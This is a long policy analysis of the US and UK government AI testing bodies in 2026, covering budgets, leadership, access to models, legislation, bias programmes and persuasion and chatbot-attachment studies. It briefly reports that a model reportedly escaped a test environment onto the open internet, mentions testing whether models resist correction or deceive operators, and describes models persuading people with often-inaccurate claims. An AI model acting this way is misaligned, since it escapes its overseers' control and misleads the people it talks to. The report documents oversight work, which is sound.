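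The benchmark measures a model's knowledge of the chemistry, whether its danger ratings match those of experts, and whether it answers the questions anyway. The models' ratings differed significantly from the experts'. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when they rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit, but they showed no such pattern. Sehwag was most surprised that the models usually answered even the questions they had flagged.

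Sehwag also said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. The published figures do not show this, because Scale tested models rather than novices. The best model was right about 67% of the time. It might help a beginner a good deal with a question they could never have answered alone, or it might ruin a long procedure with one confident mistake. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes future scores more reliable. Scale also has a commercial interest in the result, since it builds tests for governments and told FedScoop it could easily repeat the exercise in any domain they care about.

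DualChem is evidence that the US centre chose the subject and took part in twenty months of joint work on it, but the results are Scale's. FedScoop does not report that the centre has used the benchmark to test a model before release.

### When the evaluations stopped

The last evaluation the centre published alone, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on 1 May 2026. That week the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the department had then removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation.

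On 2 June Trump signed the executive order that assigned a classified benchmarking process to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that story, describes a pause while the government put the order into effect. Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* gives the same account but no time limit. Both rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

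The Kimi K3 report of 23 July is hard to reconcile with a complete ban. The officials may have exempted Chinese models, which the Action Plan had required the centre to assess publicly where appropriate. Or they may have allowed this report because the UK institute was a joint author and could have published the findings itself. In the public record, the centre's own evaluations end on 1 May and its joint ones on 23 July.

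If the pause was meant to last only until the order took effect, it should have ended in the summer. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is accurate about reports on models but too broad as a description of all its research, because the practices for control incidents had come out three weeks earlier.

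### What Congress asked

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was the first to object. In a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) praised the centre's work on Chinese models and asked the administration to let it keep publishing "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should have a large role, but worried that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers, who had been using the centre's findings.

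In early August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the White House about the assessment of frontier models more generally, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), they asked what process and standards officials use to decide whether to limit access to a model. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

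The most specific questions came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. On 13 August Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to explain four things by 1 September:

- why officials had removed two leaders of the centre since April, deleted the description of the testing agreements and blocked the centre's reports;
- what the department would do about Kimi K3's weak safeguards, and about reports that the model had escaped a test environment onto the open internet;
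- how it would measure the risks of open Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director;
- whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

The May report on V4 Pro had already left out political narratives a month before the Journal's story, so the reported June order cannot explain that omission.

It is unclear whether Lutnick replied to Khanna. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's cyber office declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the testing framework that it had requested under freedom-of-information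 law, despite an agreement the two had reached in September after a lawsuit.

### Three explanations for the silence

Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is testing in secret, testing openly but withholding the findings, or no longer testing. The difference matters because a secret test can still lead a developer to fix a dangerous model. Withheld findings may help the government but leave other companies and researchers to discover the same weakness themselves.

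The available evidence suggests that the centre continued testing. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had. The centre also seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government's export controls took the model offline. Both pieces of evidence predate the autumn, and neither shows which risks the testers examined.

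Developers' reports offer partial evidence of whether the US centre's work continued. When companies release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes how the model was tested. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The centre may have found nothing, may have given its results to the companies in confidence, or may not have looked. The last possibility is plausible because a centre with $10 million a year cannot test everything.

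Better evidence would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Secret testing | Developers confirm that they gave the centre models; members of Congress receive classified results; joint work with the NSA and the energy laboratories grows |
| Findings withheld | Finished but unpublished reports come to light through a lawsuit, an inspector general or a later release |
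| Testing stopped | Developers say that requests have ceased; testing agreements lapse; the testers leave or move to writing guidance |

The government could clear up much of the doubt, without revealing any results, by publishing a yearly count of the models tested, divided by type of risk and by whether the test came before release. Such a count would be of little use to an attacker. The UK institute gave part of one in November 2024, when its leaders reported 16 evaluations but kept many of the findings private.

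### The verdict for each risk

The evidence that work continued is strongest for cyber. The centre tested cyber skills in all four of its reports, and by July 2026 it was measuring complete attacks on a simulated network, a harder and more realistic test than the puzzles of 2024. Part of the work has moved to the NSA and its partners, which are now responsible for the classified benchmarking that determines how the government treats American frontier models. The centre may still contribute to this benchmarking, but it no longer controls what the public learns from it.

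The centre also kept its work on chemistry, which expanded, judging by the public record. Its two tests with the UK institute in 2024 had no separate chemistry section, but DualChem now gives the government a substantial benchmark. Lutnick's renaming did not cause this expansion, since the partnership began four months earlier.

Biology is the hardest area to judge. The centre published its own biology results for Claude in 2024 and has published nothing comparable since. But biological risks are still on its task list, the National Institutes of Health joined the taskforce at the start, and the sources who spoke to Transformer described no change in the testing. The biology work was therefore more likely kept than dropped, but this is much less certain than for the UK institute, which published two biological studies in October 2026.

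The centre's work on loss of control narrowed. In 2024 it measured how well Claude and o1 could improve another AI model. It has published no later result of that kind for any model, and none on whether American models resist correction or deceive their operators. The October practices give developers a sensible procedure to follow when an agent ignores its limits, but they are voluntary, and developers can decide whether to report such an incident to the government.

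## Budget, staff, leadership, legal standing and access to models

By late 2026 the UK institute had about eight times the US centre's budget, but to test a new American model before release it needed the developer's agreement and, as it turned out, the White House's. The US centre had testing agreements with five developers but no permanent director.

| Body and year | Budget | Staff | Head | Parent department |
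|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | £100m to start the Taskforce | 1 AI researcher in the whole ministry in June | Ian Hogarth (chair) | DSIT |
| UK, 2024 | — | 23 technical researchers in February | Ilott (director), Hogarth (chair) | DSIT |
| UK, 2025 | — | — | Hogarth (chair) | DSIT |
| UK, 2026 | About £60m a year (an estimate, explained below) | About 100 employees in May | Adam Beaumont (interim director), later Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | DSIT, then the Cabinet Office |
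| US, 2024 | — | — | Elizabeth Kelly | Commerce (NIST) |
| US, 2025 | — | Mostly probationary employees in March | Kelly, until February | Commerce (NIST) |
| US, 2026 | Up to $10m | — | Collin Burns, Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) | Commerce (NIST) |

A dash marks a year without a reliable figure. The executive created the body in every row, and no Act of Parliament or Congress defines its job. The British staff figure for 2024 covers researchers and the one for 2026 covers all staff, but they still show that the institute grew through its change of name. No comparable series exists for the US centre, so nobody outside it can say how many testers it has gained or lost.

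### Is the American budget one-eighth of the British one?

The ratio comes from the Associated Press story of November 2026 that ABC News carried. It reported that the US centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or about £60 million at $1.33 to the pound. The exchange rate comes from a New York Times article in May, reprinted by The Star, that converted £360 million into about $480 million.

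The US figure matches the official one. Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre may have had less than that.

The British figure is harder to check. The New York Times wrote that £360 million of government money backs the institute, but did not say over how many years. If the institute had spent it all between its launch in November 2023 and May 2026, the average would be £144 million a year, or 19 times the American figure. Spread over six years, it would be £60 million a year, which matches the Associated Press ratio exactly. The longer period seems more likely for an institute of about 100 people, but that is a guess. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" of its kind, in a statement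 that included no figure, according to a Press Association report on AJ Bell's site, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

The two budgets also cover different things. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 a year. If all 100 earned that much, their pay would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's £60 million budget. Most of the rest presumably goes on computing, outside specialists and research grants, which the US centre barely offers. The American figure leaves out whatever the NSA and the energy laboratories spend on tests they run with the centre. The gap in spending on testing may therefore be smaller than eight to one.

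Salaries matter because the institute competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests. The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". That is a good sign for now, but people who take a job on those terms usually leave after a limited time.

### Four heads in two years

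The US centre's staffing trouble began before it was renamed. In February 2025 the Trump administration targeted it in a mass firing of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Probationary employees are recent hires with weaker job protection, and the institute had few other employees because it was barely a year old. A week before the firing, Vice President Vance had told the AI summit in Paris, to which the centre's staff were not invited, that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, also left that February.

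Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the planned cuts would severely damage the government's ability to research AI safety.

By 4 March the centre had escaped cuts by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits objections in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. Musk's own company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the centre. The Associated Press later wrote that the centre "has experienced departures" but gave no number, so the loss of staff since 2025 could be a handful of people or a large part of the testing team.

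The next two directors served about three months in total. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre in April 2026. According to a report in The Hill, summarised in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), the White House pushed Burns out four days later over those ties to Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. The Associated Press says the administration fired Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead describes a change of plan, and corrects an earlier version that said Burns was leaving the centre altogether. Burns may therefore have lost the directorship but stayed at the centre in another job.

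Chris Fall took over and resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. Ro Khanna's August letter treated it as a second removal, while The Hill reported that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. If The Hill is right, the resignation was unremarkable. The department still had no permanent replacement in November. Arvind Raman has been acting head since July while still serving as director of NIST. An acting head with another full-time job is poorly placed to defend a small unit when officials elsewhere want its work or its people.

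### The line to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays the report, a senior Commerce official says Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, the month Burns lost the director's post.

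On 8 November the Associated Press published a less specific account. Two former officials told it that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information relied on serving officials, so the two stories lend each other some support. In both, the staff move closer to the White House, but the form of the change is uncertain. Three people may have moved offices, or the staff may only have gained a second set of managers.

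Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might politicise decisions on anything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could serve the public from inside such institutions. No one has documented a case of an official changing a test result. Publication stopped about two months after Lutnick's invitation, which fits the critics' fear, but the reported reason was a new executive order.

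The critics may also overestimate how independent the centre was to begin with. Lutnick had been able to rewrite its tasks in a press release, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. No law protected its independence, which depended on a custom of leaving NIST's scientists alone.

Others argue that a place nearer the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is little sign of either so far. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved, although the project is close to the centre's own cyber work. The centre's budget was still $10 million in November, but budgets take a year or more to change. Cairncross's office also has the power, which the centre lacks, to get a quick answer from an AI company.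 It showed this in September, when it asked two companies to keep their models from the British.

The British institute moved closer to the prime minister in the same year and continued to speak openly. Its directors' November letter was bleak, but it was published, though a prime minister who disliked the message could have withheld it. However, the British move was official and public, while what is known of the American one comes from unnamed sources.

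### The bill to put the US centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bipartisan bill that would establish the centre in statute. The bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could not abolish the centre, or overrule any tasks the law assigned it, without Congress.

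The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides each year in separate spending bills how much the centre gets. At full funding, the centre would have about a quarter of the UK institute's estimated budget. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would give the centre a larger budget than the UK institute. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

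The committee's vote moved the bill towards the full House, and the Senate would also have to pass it. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as a $10 million division of the Commerce Department, using a name that is not in the bill. Obernolte also has a draft law with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would combine a statute for the centre with safety provisions for frontier models. The draft would override many state AI laws, which could attract supporters of a single national rule but lose the votes of those who want to keep their state's laws.

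### Which department the UK institute belongs to

The footer of the AI Security Institute's own website still placed it within DSIT on 30 November 2026, but the institute's page on the government website lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

The second page is right, as the Cabinet Office's announcement of the July reorganisation confirms, and the footer is out of date. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a letter from three ministers, dated 8 September, assigns the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that houses Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

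The reorganisation divided the rest of AI policy between the business department, which took AI growth and infrastructure, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance, which will set overall strategy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the prime minister's office and the business department and attends Cabinet. The institute therefore has more direct access to the prime minister than it had through DSIT, but its minister also works for the department responsible for growing the AI industry.

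Its leadership changed at about the same time. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, was interim director in May. By September Henry de Zoete was director, and the November letter named Nate Burnikell as a director too. Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute's research programme, stepped back at the end of September from two full-time jobs, as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Hogarth, the institute's chair since the start, was still in that post in May.

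On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute would take on the job of working out, with the National Cyber Security Centre, how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government would also extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its systems, and ministers would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control. It will not be clear whether the institute's own budget has grown until the government divides up the Budget's £500 million.

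### The American agreements

The US centre's formal access to models grew after its renaming. The Commerce Department's May 2026 announcement brought the number of developers with agreements to five, including xAI, which had first signed in early 2025. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, but according to Axios the department had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

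The new terms could matter more than the number of signatures. Lutnick's list omits loss of control. If the parties rewrote the broad 2024 agreements around that list, a developer might reasonably decline a test of whether its model resists correction, because it had not agreed to one. This is an inference from the department's description and may be wrong.

All the agreements are voluntary, but the US government can press a developer in ways the British government cannot. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A company that might face such an order has good reason to stay on friendly terms with US government testers.

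### The model that Britain did not see

The UK institute's access had never looked better than in April 2026. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Five months later, Anthropic left it out:

- **Early September:** the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.
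- **By 9 September:** the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute.
- **24 September:** Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day.
- **11 October:** The Telegraph reported that Britain would get its access back.
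- **12 October:** Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

Anthropic reportedly refused the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second refusal within a month, though other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

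Politico's story suggests that Anthropic was doing what its government wanted. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, run by Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the US centre. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. At first the decision had looked like the company's own. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

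That last claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month, unless American testers had already finished testing the model. It is also unclear whether the request came before or after Anthropic's decision.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". On 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Andy Burnham in the Commons about the report. Burnham did not answer the question, but agreed that AI poses risks to national security and said it could also help to reduce them. The Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and cited the test of GPT-6 Astra.

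The gap in access may have lasted longer than the usual figure of 17 days, which *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Measured from the first reports about Mythos 5.1, the gap was more than a month, a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

Narayan credited close work with the US government and a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but warned in an interview with Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about whether such access will last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan's announcement did not name the models, so it does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The institute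 did evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn.

Even when the institute gets a leading model, its researchers receive no information about how the company trained and built it, according to The New York Times. They can find out how the model behaves, but they may have to guess why it behaves that way.

### Should the UK institute have legal powers?

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, took up this weakness on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. The MPs praise what the institute has achieved through voluntary cooperation, but point out that this does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. They also list the lack of a power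 to restrict or halt a model's deployment, which would matter most in such a disagreement.

A power to demand models would work well against a company that wants to sell in Britain but avoid testing, because Parliament could make the test a condition of sale. The power would have been much less effective in September, when Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and there was no British sale to attach a condition to. A British order would also have exposed the company to competing demands from the British and American governments, and the American government can block its exports. The committee acknowledges part of this problem, noting that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. It proposes combining domestic law with an international convention.

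Companies have let the institute attack their unreleased systems partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If it gained that power, a developer might hand over only the legal minimum, expecting the findings to become evidence against it. The government could reduce this risk by letting the institute obtain models and giving a separate regulator the power to stop a release. But companies would know that the regulator depended on the institute's reports, so they might still hold back.

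In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures he announced that day concern essential services and incident reporting, and do not include a right to test models. He told developers who cannot control a system's risks "do not release the system", but he had no power to enforce this advice.

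Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They propose that it help British testing companies grow, define what the government should require of anyone who tests AI for critical infrastructure, and lead research on verification, which means checking whether developers' claims about their systems are true. The institute could do this work if access failed again, but it would still need access to models before release, because a government can't learn what an unreleased model can do by working on standards. They also warn against turning the institute into a research funder, though it already runs a £27 million alignment programme with its partners.

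### The international network

The network of safety institutes that Gina Raimondo announced in 2024 still exists, but in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American members had already removed the word from their own names. Measurement is also the work that members could most easily still agree on, because Lutnick had told the US centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and several other members belong to governments that regulate AI.

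Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. They cite the British government's announcement of a planned network, so the figure may include institutes that had only been promised at the time. The New York Times lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Australia opened its institute in 2026, after Leung travelled there to meet government leaders.

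The members' most practical link may be Inspect, the UK institute's free program for testing AI models, which several national institutes now use, including the American one. Shared tools let governments compare results without having the same policy. But an institute still needs a model to test, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could decide when an ally got access to one.

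## What became of the work on bias and harms to society

In February 2025, Peter Kyle ruled out bias as a focus for the UK institute and named two programmes that were dealing with it instead. One ended the following month, and the other continues, though official descriptions of its main fund do not mention bias. The institute continued to study persuasion, misinformation and emotional reliance on chatbots, in experiments with thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of people. In the United States, the Trump administration reportedly removed fairness from the US institute's research agreements three months before renaming it, and then used the word "bias" with a different meaning.

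### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection and Kyle's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest case against the change on the day Kyle announced it. In his statement in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that governments must deal with national security and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he said there was still a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence that AI can amplify social and political biases and lead to discrimination. *The Independent* reports that he also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms if the institute would not deal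 with them.

Kyle never answered him by name. The closest Kyle came to a reply was in the letter to Chi Onwurah ten days later, where he wrote that his department was already addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. He said the challenge supported "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", and described the assurance work only as making sure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

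Not everyone outside government wanted the institute to do more on social harms. Bhatti, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government was "doubling down" on a narrow view of AI risk. She wanted the institute to become a centre for good practice in using AI. She assumed that its focus was already narrow before Kyle renamed it, which is consistent with its publications on bias.

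### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

DSIT launched the Challenge, a grant competition, in 2023, the same year it set up the institute, so it did not design the Challenge to take over the institute's work. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the competition gave just over £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025. The grants totalled less than 1% of the institute's estimated budget for a single year. When Kyle wrote to Onwurah, the competition had at most five weeks left.

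| Project | What the team examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Open University | Software that predicts which students need help | Varying levels of gender and disability bias between courses |
| Alan Turing Institute | FinBERT, a model that judges the mood of financial news | No significant gap between samples from richer and poorer parts of the world, but inconsistent results on real news |
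| King's College London | Foresight, a model being piloted to predict cardiac arrest in hospital | Worse predictions for patients with short medical records; too few women in the training data |
| Coefficient Systems | Language models used to rank CVs | Racial and gender bias, which varied with the job |

DSIT concluded that every project had detected some bias. That is a generous reading of the FinBERT project, whose main comparison found no significant gap.

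Only the last project tested general-purpose language models, so it comes closest to what the institute might have done. ACE (2024), a Home Office unit that brings suppliers together, reported that Coefficient and its partner Bays Consulting won £100,000 for the project. They had a language model write sets of eight CVs, identical except for the names, for each of four jobs. They then asked nine models to choose the most qualified candidate, 200 times for each job and model. One model favoured black candidates and women for a job in human resources, but Asian candidates and men for one in software engineering. Pooling the results for these two jobs could have hidden the difference between men and women.

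The team compared models by their disparate impact ratio, which is usually one group's success rate divided by the most successful group's rate. For example, if each set of eight CVs has two names from each of four ethnic groups, a fair model should put each group first about 50 times in 200, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 12. If the model puts one group first 80 times and each of the others 40 times, the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5. American regulators have traditionally treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

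This was better evidence on bias than anything the institute had published, but it was a single study of models that developers have since replaced. The team turned its method into a free toolkit, Fairground, and planned to develop it into a commercial service. An employer can still run the test, but the government no longer pays anyone to run it on each new model.

### AI assurance

AI assurance means checking an AI system and giving customers or regulators evidence that they can trust it, much as an auditor does for a company's accounts. A bias audit of a hiring tool is one example. DSIT's programme is meant to help the market of private firms that do this checking grow, and its officials do not check systems themselves.

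The programme also began before the renaming, when DSIT planned an online platform for information about assurance, a toolkit for small companies, and joint research with the institute. In September 2025 DSIT expanded the programme with its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which describes a market short of skilled people and struggling to keep up with AI development. The ministerial statement published by UK Parliament lists three commitments: a consortium to work towards an assurance profession, a framework of the skills that assurers need, and a fund for new methods.

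The UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is worth £11 million, nearly 24 times as much as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government said in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* that applications would open in the spring. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the fund as active in July 2026. It describes the fund's purpose as developing ways to check "highly capable AI systems" in eight industrial sectors, and does not mention bias or discrimination. An applicant could propose a method for testing bias, but it is unclear whether the fund has paid for one, or has paid out anything.

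Kyle wanted to take work on bias away from the institute, but it also has a part in the assurance work. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the institute and the National Physical Laboratory are central to the consortium's work on innovation and measurement. If that work produced a standard test for bias in frontier models, the institute would probably have helped write it.

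Kyle's reply was accurate when he gave it but out of date within weeks. Neither programme regularly tests frontier models for bias, and the department he referred to has since lost its functions to other ministries. Birtwistle was right to doubt that there was a plan to address bias, though his fear that the institute might look only at national security was less justified.

### Persuasion and misinformation

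The institute was in the middle of a very large study of persuasion when Kyle spoke. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected the data for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025, so the institute's name changed during the fieldwork. The journal *Science* published the study in December 2025. Five of its ten authors, including joint lead author Kobi Hackenburg, worked at the institute.

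The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and had them discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that was trying to win them over, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in this group minus the average in a control group that had no such conversation. Across 707 issues, the researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant:

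| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o, a model of the same size | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

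The last row goes against the common fear that AI will sway voters by tailoring its message to each of them. The third row is more worrying, because the method it describes raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Someone with modest equipment could do the same, and no company would be able to stop them.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which was often wrong. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims, compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The errors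 look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But all the participants were paid to take a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people may choose to have a long, fact-filled argument with a chatbot in their own time.

Some of the same researchers tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters took 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over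 debaters who had since received extra coaching.

In the final experiment, which measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier results as people adjusting their ratings out of politeness, although the canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually work.

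Misinformation has had less attention, and the findings are less alarming. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute reported a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters who use them to look up political issues. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's conclusion that, in real-world settings, chatbots may not increase belief in misinformation any more than searching the web does. The two results are compatible, because a model told to persuade gives worse information than one that is only answering questions.

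### Emotional reliance and effects on institutions

DSIT's founding paper had listed psychological effects among the institute's subjects, but the large trials came after the renaming. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave people chatbots of varying friendliness and followed the participants for a month.

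The researchers controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside a model. They replaced the model's internal state as it writes, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector for seeking a relationship and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Participants could not easily undo the effect by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

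In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. The difference in attachment grew over the month, with people who had the warmer versions about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

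Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. The similarity is suggestive, but the trial does not show that anyone became addicted. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad when something ends. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to them at random.

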